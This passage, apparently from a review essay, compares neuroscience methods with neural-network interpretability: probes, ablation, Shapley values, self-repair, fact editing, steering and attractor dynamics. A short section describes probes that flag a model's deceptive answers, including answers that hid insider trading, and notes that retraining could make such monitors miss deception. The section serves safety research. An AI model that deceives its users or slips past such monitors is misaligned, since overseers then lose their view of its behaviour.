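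A probe can also mislead researchers about which units matter. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, note that linear probes rank highly selective units as the most important. Yet removing such units reduced performance only slightly, and in some cases not at all.

BERT and the other networks in these experiments are also old and small by current standards, so their results aren't measurements of today's models. But the two-unit network shows that the problem doesn't depend on size. Hu and colleagues still list the difference between represented and used information among the main obstacles to explaining networks.

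### Probes as monitors

Researchers now often train probes on large language models to warn of bad behaviour, which requires much less than explaining how the models work. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a linear probe could distinguish honest from deceptive answers by a version of Meta's Llama 3.3, including answers in which the model hid insider trading. When set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary conversations by mistake, the probe caught between 95 and 99 per cent of the deceptive answers. The researchers still thought it too unreliable as a defence. In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind described probes that detect attempts to misuse the company's Gemini models. Existing designs worked poorly on very long inputs, and the researchers developed new ones that worked better.

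A probe can work as an alarm for deception even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. But further training might remove or alter that information without changing the model's behaviour, and the probe would then miss deception it used to catch. In Byrnes's terms, such probes are ersatz interpretability, because they provide clues without explaining how the model comes to deceive.

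### Strong signals and weak ones

A probe can only find a variable that someone has thought to look for. Researchers with no particular variable in mind often start with the patterns that account for most of the activity, assuming these matter most. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses experiments that three of its authors published in 2024 to show that this assumption can be badly wrong.

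They trained small networks to answer yes-or-no questions about two unrelated features of a list of binary digits. The easy feature was linear, so a weighted sum of the digits was enough to compute it. The hard feature was highly nonlinear. The simplest example of a nonlinear feature is XOR, which is true when exactly one of two digits is 1. No weighted sum with a single threshold can compute XOR. With weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b, the two true cases require w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The two false cases require b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, a contradiction.

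The networks learned both features perfectly, even for lists that were not in their training data. The two features had equivalent roles in the layer just before the output, because the final step for each was a weighted sum of the same activations. Yet the easy feature accounted for more than 50 per cent of the variance in that layer and the hard one for about 5 per cent. Most single units responded to the easy feature. Even units with information about the hard one usually varied more with the easy one, so a researcher who measured their tuning might well have mislabelled them.

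The gap arose partly because networks tend to learn simple features first, and whatever they learn first ends up with a stronger signal. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Most of the rest arose because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, and mixing them spreads the signal over more dimensions. Features common in the training data also have an advantage. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks, and under several training methods.

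An idealised network shows what this does to the usual analyses. Let e and h stand for the easy and the hard feature, each independently +1 or −1, and suppose that a layer has two units with activations 3e and h. The output depends only on the sign of each activation, so both features are equally available to it. But the variance of 3e is 9 and the variance of h is 1. The first principal component is therefore e, with 90 per cent of the total variance, and a researcher who keeps only that component loses h. In a regression, a rival model that computes only e can predict 90 per cent of the variance, which would be an excellent score in neuroscience, even though the model lacks one of the two features that the output depends on.

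### Comparing patterns of similarity

Researchers often want to compare two systems whose parts don't correspond, such as a brain and a network. Representational similarity analysis avoids matching neurons to units by comparing which stimuli each system treats as alike. For every pair of stimuli i and j, researchers calculate how different the responses are, for example as the distance

D(i, j) = √((a₁ᵢ − a₁ⱼ)² + … + (aₙᵢ − aₙⱼ)²)

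where a₁ᵢ is the activation of unit 1 for stimulus i. They do the same for the second system. The similarity of systems A and B is then

R = correlation of D_A(i, j) with D_B(i, j) over all pairs i < j

Dipani and Ratan Murty also compared brains and networks in this way, using the 132,355 pairs formed by their 515 photographs. For the face area, the median correlation between people was 0.99 after correction for noise, and the best network fell 0.43 short of that. For the scene area, the best network fell short by 0.75. These gaps are wider than those for average responses.

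The method makes the idealised network, which computes both features, look almost identical to a network that computes only the easy feature, and unlike one that computes only the hard feature. Since e and h can each be +1 or −1, there are four possible stimuli and six pairs. In the idealised network, the distance is 2 for the two pairs that differ only in h, 6 for the two that differ only in e, and about 6.3 for the two that differ in both. These distances have a correlation of 0.998 with those in a network whose single unit has the activation e, and −0.44 with those in a network whose single unit has the activation h. If both features had equally strong signals, both correlations would be 0.5.

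Lampinen and colleagues found much the same in trained networks. Networks that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to those that computed only the easy one, while networks trained only on the hard feature did not look especially similar even to one another. Networks trained on several hard features also resembled networks trained on easy ones more than they resembled each other, though the easy-feature networks could not do the hard tasks.

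High similarity between a brain and a network may therefore mean only that both contain the same simple features. Low similarity is also ambiguous, because two systems can compute the same thing in ways that produce different patterns. Dipani and Ratan Murty claim, and their results show, that the networks' units respond differently from the brain's face and scene areas, but these results cannot show how much the computations differ.

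Lampinen and colleagues have some sympathy with the objection that the strong signals are strong for good reasons and that calling this a bias is unfair. The easy feature does affect the network's behaviour, and networks that share it are partly alike. The researchers object to the conclusions people draw when they treat variance as a measure of importance. Giving every dimension equal weight would not solve the problem, because most of the dimensions in their network had no effect on its answers and would fill the analysis with noise.

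They also describe an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which is a way of calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. A computer can carry out every step correctly while each intermediate result looks meaningless to anyone without the key. The method is very slow, and there is no particular reason to expect training to produce anything like it. But it shows that a system can use a variable without representing it in a form that ordinary analyses can read, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the variable is absent.

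Intervening on a network only partly helps, because researchers usually choose what to alter from the signals they have found. They may confirm that a strong signal matters and never test the weak one. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible, then checking which parts of it the known signals explain. This would work well in their small networks, where someone who altered the strong signal would see only one of the two answers change and would know to keep looking. Nobody has a complete list of what a large language model can do, so an overlooked signal there might be harder to notice.

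## Lesions and stimulation

Recording can show that a part of a brain or network carries information, but not that the system uses that information. To find out, researchers have to change the part and see what happens. They can destroy it, silence it temporarily or stimulate it.

A lesion is permanent damage. If an animal loses an ability after a lesion, that ability must have depended on the damaged part, though perhaps only because that part kept another one working. The brain may adapt before researchers test the animal, so a lesion with no lasting effect doesn't prove that the part did nothing. Temporary silencing, with a drug or with light, gives the brain less time to adapt, and researchers can test the same animal again once the effect wears off. Stimulation can show that activity in one place is enough to set off a behaviour in an otherwise working brain, but the brain may normally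 produce that behaviour in another way.

Ablation is the network counterpart of both lesions and silencing, because a network's weights stay fixed unless someone retrains it. Researchers set activations to zero, or replace them with their average or with values from an unrelated input. The choice matters because the rest of the network may never normally receive a value of zero.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. In the search for the carried 1, a successful copy should have changed the answer from 42 to 32. Patching is more informative than ablation because it lets researchers predict which wrong answer the model will give.

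Steering is the counterpart of stimulation. Researchers replace the activations a with

a′ = a + αv

where v is a chosen pattern and α sets its strength. They often calculate v by subtracting the average activations for one set of texts, such as rude replies, from the average for another, such as polite ones.

These experiments are much easier to do in a network than in a brain, but the results can be just as hard to interpret.

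### When removing a part changes nothing

Suppose an output is the larger of two signals, A and B. Both equal 1, and removing a signal sets it to 0. The output stays at 1 if either signal is removed alone, but falls to 0 if both are removed. Someone who removes only one signal at a time may conclude that neither matters.

The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, divides the credit by considering every order in which the parts could be added. If A comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and B then adds nothing. If B comes first, A adds nothing. A's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders:

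½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

B's value is also ½, and together they account for the whole output.

Now suppose that the output is the smaller of the two signals. Removing either one abolishes it, but the Shapley values are still ½ each, because whichever signal comes second contributes everything. Shapley values alone therefore can't distinguish a circuit with a spare part from one that needs both parts. The interaction between the parts can:

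interaction = (joint contribution of A and B) − (contribution of A without B) − (contribution of B without A)

A negative result means that the parts duplicate each other, and a positive one means that they depend on each other.

| | Output is the larger signal | Output is the smaller signal |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after removing A alone | 0 | 1 |
| Loss after removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of A | ½ | ½ |
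| Interaction | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 |

The primate system for quick eye movements resembles the circuit with a spare. Two areas, the frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain, connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. *Methods matter*, a review of lesion and silencing techniques, reports that stimulating either area makes the eyes move. Destroying one area causes only temporary deficits, but destroying both causes lasting ones. Stimulating each area revealed a possible backup that destroying only one would have missed.

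Backups can also be groups of parts. If a system produces an output when A and B both work or when C and D both work, A is neither necessary nor sufficient for the output, but the first pair can't produce it without A. *Lost in translation* argues that calling single parts "necessary" or "sufficient" works for simple causal chains but not for systems like this.

### A network that plays Space Invaders

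Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tested lesion methods on a network of 19 units that played the game Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm had produced both the network's connections and their weights. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human.

They first silenced one unit at a time. Two input units were important, but silencing most others, including an output unit called node 0, made little difference. They then cut one connection at a time, and the most damaging cut was to a connection from node 0 to itself. That cut did more harm than silencing the whole node, which removed all 11 of its connections.

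Node 0 stood for taking no action. One input excited it, and its connection to itself inhibited it. When Fakhar and Hilgetag cut the self-connection, node 0 became overactive and the player froze. When they also cut the exciting input, the network played properly again. Neuroscientists have seen similar cases in animals, where a second lesion partly or completely reverses the impairment caused by the first, and call this the Sprague effect.

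Fakhar and Hilgetag then estimated Shapley values by removing many different combinations of parts. They chose the combinations at random because the number of possible combinations doubles with every extra part. Node 0 now ranked as the most important unit, and its self-connection as the most important connection. They conclude that single lesions gave a biased picture.

That is only partly convincing. The intact network plays about as well without node 0, so the single lesion correctly showed that this network doesn't need it. The Shapley value measures something different, because it averages node 0's contribution over networks that have lost various other parts too. Fakhar and Hilgetag could explain the result only after examining the wiring and activity around node 0. They acknowledge that a Shapley value doesn't show what a part computes, though it did lead them to examine node 0. Later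 work by Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (2024), argues that a unit's activity can also be a poor guide to how much it contributes.

### The finches that recovered

A male zebra finch learns one courtship song and repeats it almost unchanged. A brain area called HVC is thought to generate the song's timing, and another area, Nif, sends excitatory signals to HVC. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) destroyed Nif in five birds. When the birds started singing again two days later, their songs were much the same as before.

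In five other birds, the researchers silenced Nif with a drug. These birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs were as unstructured as the babbling of young finches or the songs of adults without an HVC. Injecting the drug slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no such effect, so the change in song was probably not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side of the brain, to see what happened between the damage and the recovery. HVC's resting activity fell sharply and recovered over the following hours. The song was distorted at first but reliably back to normal by the second day. In a computer model, HVC neurons without Nif's input often failed to fire, so the chain of activity behind the song slowed or stopped early. Lowering the neurons' firing thresholds restored the chain. Real songs also slowed, stopped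 early and then recovered, which supports the model, although other mechanisms could have had the same effect.

Rats showed the same pattern. They learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and could still do it after large permanent lesions of the motor cortex. But briefly silencing a much smaller part of the motor cortex ruined their performance, and so did stimulating it.

Otchy and colleagues call an input permissive if a circuit needs it to keep working but gets no essential information from it, and instructive if it provides such information. A radio's power cable is permissive and its aerial is instructive. Nif seems to be permissive for adult song, and HVC can adjust to its loss. Neuroscientists had often preferred temporary silencing because it gives the brain no time to compensate, but in these animals it made the silenced areas look more important than they were. Karl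 Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, said in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) that the difference did not surprise him, because the brain operates on several time scales and any manipulation may reveal only part of how it works. *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations* (Wolff and Ölveczky, 2018) argues more broadly that causal experiments are hard to interpret when functions are distributed over large networks.

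Later work supports the conclusion about Nif. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, Trusel, Zuo and colleagues (2025) destroyed Nif, two other areas that send signals to HVC, and a fourth song area in the same birds, so that none could compensate for the loss of another. The birds' song got worse only briefly.

Trusel and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment, in which an electric current applied to Uva, an area in the thalamus, stopped songs between syllables. That result had suggested that a signal from Uva makes HVC start each syllable. When they used light to excite only the Uva neurons that connect to HVC, the song stopped in about 1 per cent of trials. When they excited the surrounding tissue as well, it stopped in about 91 per cent. This wider stimulation also made the birds blink and stop moving, even when they weren't singing, so the original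 current had probably affected nearby visual pathways. Exciting HVC stopped the song in about 87 per cent of trials, and the birds often started again from the beginning, wherever they had been interrupted. This is good evidence that HVC holds a sequence that can run by itself once started.

Recovery can also be much slower. According to *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, permanently muting many of HVC's inhibitory neurons disrupts song for 30 to 90 days. The birds eventually sing much as before, but some of HVC's activity remains abnormal, so the return of a behaviour doesn't prove that the original mechanism has recovered.

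### Language models that compensate

In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, which is a list of numbers, and the final total determines a score for every possible next word. Researchers can therefore measure a part's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the score of the expected word. They can also measure its total effect, which is how much that score falls when they ablate the part and let later parts respond. The total effect ought to be at least as large as the direct effect, since later parts may also have relied on the missing output.

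McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, often found the opposite in a Google DeepMind language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact and ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with values from other prompts. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more. Some late layers normally lower the score of the most likely word, and after an ablation they lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, these changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. If a middle layer directly added 2 points to the score, removing it would therefore lower the score by only about 0.6.

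Researchers who had seen similar backup behaviour in GPT-2 suspected that dropout caused it, because dropout trains a network to work with units missing. But DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause of compensation. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break parts of a network, which would favour robust networks, but they say this is conjecture.

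Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied ordinary text and smaller parts called attention heads, several of which make up an attention layer. They calculated

self-repair = change in score − change in the head's direct effect

For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the right word's score but ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Ablating a head that had been helping the model's prediction sometimes improved the prediction.

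Some self-repair is just arithmetic. Before calculating the scores, the model divides its final list of numbers by a scaling factor S, which depends on how large those numbers are overall. Removing a head usually makes them smaller, so S falls to S′ and everything that remains counts for more:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss, although no other part has replaced the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this scaling may account for about 30 per cent of self-repair.

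Silencing Nif in finches made it look more important for adult song than it is, while ablating a head in a language model can make the head look less important than it is. This is because HVC needed hours or days to adjust, whereas a language model compensates within a single run, without changing its weights. Hu and colleagues conclude from both cases that the effect of an intervention depends on how the rest of the system responds as well as on the part itself.

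They also describe a 2016 experiment that used this well. Li and colleagues silenced a motor-planning area on one side of a mouse's brain while the mouse was waiting to move. The silencing disturbed the area's activity, but the original pattern quickly returned once the silencing ended. When the researchers silenced both sides, the pattern did not return before the wait was over. Apparently, either side could hold the plan and restore it to the other, as in the toy case with a spare signal.

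In a language model, unlike in a mouse, researchers can measure an ablation's direct effect by holding every later part at its normal value. They can then release the later parts one at a time to see which of them compensate.

### Finding a fact and changing it

A language model may complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". To find where the answer comes from, researchers corrupt the numbers that represent "Space Needle" so that the model no longer gives it. They then restore the normal activations in one place at a time. If restoring one place brings back "Seattle", the activations there carry enough information to recover the answer.

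*Grounding Neuroscience in Behavioral Changes using Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2023) describes an account of recall that Meng and colleagues based on this method. In this account, the model encodes the subject, some units use that encoding to produce memorised properties of the subject, and later parts combine these properties into an answer. Meng and colleagues also changed facts by editing the weights of a layer that they had identified with the method. This seemed to show that researchers who locate a fact then know where to edit it.

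In 2023, Hase and colleagues tested the assumption that the best layer to edit to change a fact is the one where restoring activations best recovers it. They used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. For many facts, they compared how well restoring a layer's activations brought back the fact with how well editing that layer changed it. The two were almost unrelated, and edits often succeeded in layers where restoring activations had little effect. Knowing which layer was usually best to edit was a far better guide to where to edit than knowing where the method had located a particular fact.

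Restoring activations still shows where enough information passes to produce the answer, but an edit only has to change that information somewhere along its route. If five people pass on a message, changing what the second or the fourth one says will change what arrives, no matter who knew the message first. Hase and colleagues' result nevertheless weakens one of the main practical arguments for locating things in networks, and with it the forecast that researchers might find a module for deception and delete it.

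Small, targeted changes can still work. In another study Lindsay describes, changing the activity of as few as four units let researchers control whether a language model expressed a particular fact.

### Faces, objects and language

Lesions are more informative when researchers compare two abilities. In a double dissociation, damage to one part harms the first ability and spares the second, while damage to another part does the reverse. This pattern can't be explained by one task being harder or by damage weakening the whole system. Incidental differences between tasks can still mislead researchers, as they did with the transistors that seemed specific to one game.

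In 2022, Dobs and colleagues reported a double dissociation in an image network trained to recognise both faces and objects. Ablating the units that mattered most for faces harmed face recognition much more than object recognition, and ablating the units that mattered most for objects did the opposite. The separation was clearest in the later layers. Nobody had designed the network to divide the work this way, which suggests that brains may have separate face areas partly because separating the tasks is an efficient way to do both.

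Stimulation has confirmed the role of the brain's face areas. In 2012, Parvizi and colleagues passed a current through these areas in a man with electrodes implanted for epilepsy. He said the face of the person in front of him had changed into somebody else's, but other objects did not change in the same way.

In 2024, AlKhamissi and colleagues applied a method from brain imaging to 18 language models. Neuroscientists find the language areas in a person's brain by scanning the person while they read sentences and lists of made-up words, then looking for places that respond more strongly to the sentences. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected units in the models in the same way. Ablating these units severely harmed the models' performance on language tests, while ablating randomly chosen units did not. The selected units also matched recordings from human language areas better than random units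 did. When the researchers used similar methods to look for units specialised in reasoning or social understanding, they found them in only some of the models.

This is one of the clearest cases of method transfer, because the researchers borrowed the selection procedure unchanged and then confirmed its result by intervention. But random units are a weak control, because many language models have a few units with far larger activations than the rest, and removing those can disable a model regardless of what they represent. Equally active units that don't prefer sentences would be a better comparison. Showing that a lesion spares other abilities is also harder for language than for faces and objects, since almost every test of a language model uses language. Even with better controls, the method would show only which units matter for language, not how they process a sentence.

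### Reward, pleasure and wanting

James Olds and Peter Milner discovered reward stimulation by accident in 1953, when a rat kept going back to the spot where they had passed a current through its brain. They then gave rats a lever that switched the current on. Some rats with electrodes in certain parts of the brain pressed it hundreds or thousands of times an hour. In later experiments, some hungry rats chose the current over food. Many people concluded that Olds and Milner had found the brain's pleasure centre.

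Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, gave human patients similar control over their own electrodes. One patient, described in 1963, most often pressed a button that made him feel he was about to recall a memory. He kept pressing it to try to bring the memory back, although another button gave him more pleasure. Another patient, known as B-19, pressed a button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the researchers took it away. Heath stimulated B-19's brain as part of an attempt to change his sexual orientation, and Heath's work has since drawn severe ethical criticism.

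The psychologist Kent Berridge and his colleagues later argued that such stimulation can make an animal want something without increasing its enjoyment of it. They measured enjoyment by rats' facial expressions rather than by lever-pressing. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. In 1991, Berridge and Valenstein reported that stimulation which made rats eat more did not increase their signs of enjoying the taste. Other rats that had lost almost all their dopamine, a chemical closely involved in reward, no longer sought food but still reacted to sugar with apparent pleasure.

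The dispute is not completely settled. Some of Heath's patients said the current felt good, and an electrode excites many kinds of cell, so stimulation in different places may have had different effects. But a rat's frequent pressing doesn't by itself show that it enjoys the current. This also weakens one of the examples in Pope's case for optimism, because the pressing showed that the current increased reward-seeking but not that it increased the reward the rats perceived.

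Steering raises the same problem. Suppose researchers build a pattern from honest and dishonest answers, add it to a model's activations and get more true statements. The pattern might have made the model more honest, or just more cautious, so that it avoids claims that could be false. To find out which, the researchers need a measure that honesty and caution should affect differently, like the rats' faces, rather than more tests of the same kind. For instance, they could ask the model about a mistake it has clearly made. An honest model should admit the mistake plainly, while one that is only more cautious might give a vague answer.

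### How reliable is steering?

Steering can have dramatic effects. In May 2024, Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models, and the model began to bring up the bridge in almost any conversation. Lindsay describes a more precise experiment on a language model trained on lists of Othello moves. Researchers trained a probe to decode the board state from the model's activations, then altered the activations until the probe decoded a different board. The model's moves also changed, which is much better evidence that the model uses this information than the probe's accuracy alone.

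Steering has proved less dependable in tests on many inputs and models. In 2025, Braun and colleagues compared several ways of building steering patterns. All of them worked on average, but the effect varied greatly between inputs and was often the opposite of what was intended. Patterns worked better when the examples used to build them differed in a consistent direction. The same year, Da Silva and colleagues tested three methods of altering a model's internal processing on up to 36 models. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

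AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, compared steering with simpler alternatives in Google's Gemma 2 models. Asking for the desired behaviour in the prompt worked better than any method that altered activations. This is a serious objection to using steering for everyday control of models. The result matters less for safety research, where people may want to influence a model that does not follow instructions, but the tests give little reason to think steering would be dependable there either.

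*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) offers a reason why researchers often have to steer so strongly to get an effect. In five of the seven model families studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added. The contributions of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). If both contributions are equally large, the second therefore removes about a fifth of the first. Layers further apart showed no such pattern.

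The models learned to do this during training, and they do it in normal operation as well as after damage. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. It cancelled changes in some directions almost completely and reinforced changes in a smaller set of others.

The average correction can't explain why steering needs extreme amplification. If the next layer removed a fifth of an added pattern, researchers could compensate by making the pattern 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as strong. Correction could explain the extreme amplification only if the added patterns lie mainly in the directions that the next layer cancels. Researchers could test this by measuring how strongly the next layer corrects each pattern and checking whether the patterns it corrects most are the hardest to steer with.

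## The geometry and dynamics of whole populations

In the 1980s, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded from the motor cortex of monkeys reaching in different directions. Each cell fired most for one direction but also for many others, so no single cell showed where the arm was about to go. The researchers gave each cell an arrow pointing in its preferred direction, lengthened the arrow when the cell fired more, and added up the arrows. Their sum pointed close to the direction of the reach.

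Hu and colleagues recount how such results shifted attention from single selective cells to the information many cells carry jointly, and later to how that joint activity changes over time. Neuroscientists picture the joint activity as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. If two neurons fire 30 and 10 spikes a second, the point is at (30, 10), and it moves as the rates change. A thousand neurons need a thousand axes, which nobody can imagine, but distances and angles work the same way. The point often stays near a much simpler curve or surface, called a manifold. For example, as a fly turns full circle, the joint activity of its compass neurons goes round a loop.

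Lindsay's example of an explanation at this level is the idea that the visual system "untangles" objects. Photographs of one object from many angles produce a crumpled sheet of points, tangled with the sheets for other objects. Successive brain areas smooth and separate the sheets until cells in later areas can easily tell the objects apart. This idea suggests experiments, though it is not a quantitative model.

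This way of looking at activity also suits artificial networks, because it doesn't matter where in a layer a unit sits.

### Keeping the eyes still

After a person glances to the left, the eye muscles have to keep pulling, or the eyes would slide back towards the centre. The command for the glance is a brief burst of spikes that specifies roughly how fast the eyes should move. Cells in the brainstem add up these bursts and then fire at a steady rate that matches the eyes' new position. Adding up speed to get position is called integration in mathematics, so neuroscientists call these cells the eye-position integrator.

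A single cell forgets most inputs in well under a second, yet the eyes can hold their position for many seconds in the dark. In 1996, Sebastian Seung proposed that the cells excite one another just enough to replace what each of them loses. In a memory with only one unit, this means

a(next) = w × a(now) + input

where w is the weight of the unit's connection to itself. If w is 1, the unit holds its value for ever. If w is 0.95, it keeps 0.95²⁰ of its value after 20 steps, or about 36 per cent. If w is 1.05, the value grows to 2.65 times its original size in the same time. The feedback therefore has to be very precise.

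Two units can store a value as a position along a line. Suppose that at each step both units take the average of their two activations. The state (3, 1) moves to (2, 2) and stays there, while (6, 0) moves to (3, 3). Every state with equal activations stays where it is, and these states form a line. A push away from the line disappears after one step, but a push along it lasts. This is called a line attractor, and in Seung's theory the position along the line stores the position of the eyes.

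The Transmitter uses the integrator as its example of a causal explanation in neuroscience, though it says only that the mechanism "is thought to be" a line attractor. Some of the evidence comes from a 2001 study in goldfish, in which Aksay and colleagues injected current into single integrator cells. A cell's firing changed during the injection and then returned to its earlier level, which suggests that the network holds the memory, not the cell alone. But in 2011 Miri and colleagues found that integrator cells in zebrafish hold their activity for very different lengths of time. With a single line attractor, the whole population should drift back at one slow rate, so the simplest version of the theory is incomplete.

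### Finding where a network comes to rest

A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself at every step, so it can contain attractors too. Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, described a way to find them. Let F(a) be the state that the network moves to from state a while its input stays constant. At a fixed point, F(a) equals a. A computer searches for such points by starting from states the network actually visits and adjusting the state, not the weights, to minimise

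q(a) = ½ |F(a) − a|²

which is half the squared length of the network's next move. (Sussillo and Barak wrote this for continuous time, using the speed at which the state changes.) In the two-unit memory, (3, 1) moves by (−1, 1), so q is ½ × (1 + 1) = 1. At (2, 2), q is zero. The search also finds slow points, where q is small but not zero and the network lingers for a while.

The next step is to see what happens close to each point. If δ is a small displacement from a fixed point, then

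δ(next) ≈ M δ(now)

where M is a table of numbers called the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is how much unit i's next activation changes for each small change in unit j's present one. Along certain directions, M only stretches or shrinks the displacement, and the factor by which it does so is an eigenvalue. If an eigenvalue's size is below 1, a disturbance in that direction dies away. If it is above 1, the disturbance grows, and if it is very close to 1, the disturbance persists. Eigenvalues that are complex numbers mean that the state rotates.

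In the two-unit memory, every entry of M is ½. The direction (1, 1) has eigenvalue 1 and the direction (1, −1) has eigenvalue 0, so only pushes along the line persist. In a trained network, a row of fixed or slow points, each with one eigenvalue near 1 and the rest well below it, is good evidence of a line attractor.

One of Sussillo and Barak's networks had learned to remember the positions of three switches. It had eight stable fixed points, one for each possible setting. Saddle points lay between them, where the state was stable in most directions but could move away in either of two opposite directions, like a ball on a mountain pass. An input that flipped a switch pushed the state past a saddle point to the stable fixed point for the new setting.

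The method needs the network's equations, which researchers have for an artificial network but not for a brain, so it is easier to use on artificial networks than on the living systems that inspired the method.

### The same dynamics in different networks

*Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) used the method alongside recordings from monkeys. The monkeys watched a cloud of moving red and green dots, and a cue indicated whether to report the main direction of movement or the main colour. The recordings showed that information about both movement and colour reached the prefrontal cortex, so the brain had not blocked the irrelevant information before that point.

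The researchers then trained a recurrent network to do the same task, and its activity followed paths similar to the monkeys'. Under each cue, the network had a line attractor that stored the evidence for one choice over the other. Movement and colour both pushed the network's state off the line, but only the relevant evidence changed where on the line it settled.

For example, suppose a network has two units, with evidence about movement arriving at unit 1 and evidence about colour at unit 2. When movement matters, both units copy unit 1, and when colour matters, both copy unit 2. If colour evidence changes the state from (2, 2) to (2, 3), the state returns to (2, 2) when movement matters and moves on to (3, 3) when colour matters. The line and the inputs are the same in both cases. The trained network did something similar because the cue moved it into a region where its units responded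 differently to change.

This explains the network better than it explains the monkeys, because the researchers inferred the monkeys' mechanism from their resemblance to the network. Pagan and colleagues later trained rats on a similar task with sounds. They showed that networks can solve such a task in several ways, and individual rats seem to differ in which way they use.

In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied the same fixed-point analysis to recurrent networks trained to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. The networks worked largely by keeping a running total of sentiment. Positive words moved the network's state one way along an approximate line attractor, negative words moved it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it. This mechanism alone can't handle a phrase like "not good". The following year, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found that words such as "not"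 briefly push the state in other directions, which changes the effect of the next few words. Fixed-point analysis had explained an algorithm in networks that nobody had built to resemble a brain, though these networks were far simpler than a modern language model.

In a companion study, Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested how much such results depend on a network's design. They trained thousands of recurrent networks of several designs on three tasks, including the one with remembered switches. Lindsay reports that the geometry of the networks' activity varied with features unrelated to what they computed, while some aspects of their dynamics were more consistent. Networks of different designs often had the same arrangement of fixed points and similar eigenvalues around them.

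The two-unit memory shows how this can happen. If we multiply the second unit's activation by 10 and adjust the weights so the network still does the same thing, the distances between states change a great deal. Someone comparing similarity patterns might therefore conclude that the two networks are different. But the new table of weights, with rows (0.5, 0.05) and (5, 0.5), still has eigenvalues 1 and 0.

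### Networks without feedback

Transformers, unlike recurrent networks, don't feed their activations back into themselves. Each layer has its own weights and acts once on each word or part of a word, so there is no single function F to repeat. A fixed point of one layer means little because the next layer applies a different function.

Researchers can adapt the approach by treating the layers as steps in time and following how the state changes from one to the next. They can also treat each new word as a time step, since each word a model produces becomes part of the input for the next. The linear approximation still works in both cases. A Jacobian can show how a small change in one layer affects a later one, but researchers can no longer use its eigenvalues to predict what would happen if the step were repeated.

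Curves and surfaces don't depend on feedback, and one of the most detailed explanations of a language model so far is about the shape of a curve.

### How a language model counts characters

Some text, such as old emails and source code, starts a new line whenever the next word would make the line too long. A language model that continues such text has to do the same. People can see when they are running out of room, but the model receives text as a list of tokens (words or parts of words), with no information about how long each one is. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, solves this problem.

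Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually broke lines in the right places. A linear probe could read the number of characters so far in the line with an R² of 0.985, even though the model stores the count along a curve rather than a straight line. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, rather like a coiled spring. Six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variance.

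The curve is a compromise between a straight line and a separate dimension for each count. To keep 150 counts distinguishable on a straight line, the model would need very large activations for the high numbers. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart without needing such large activations or so many dimensions.

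The bending also helps the model notice when a line is nearly full. An attention head compares a pattern at the current token with patterns at earlier ones and takes most of its information from the best match. Suppose the model represents a count c as the direction at an angle of 2c degrees on a circle, and a line width k as the direction at 2k degrees. If a head turns the count forward by 10 degrees before comparing the two, their match is

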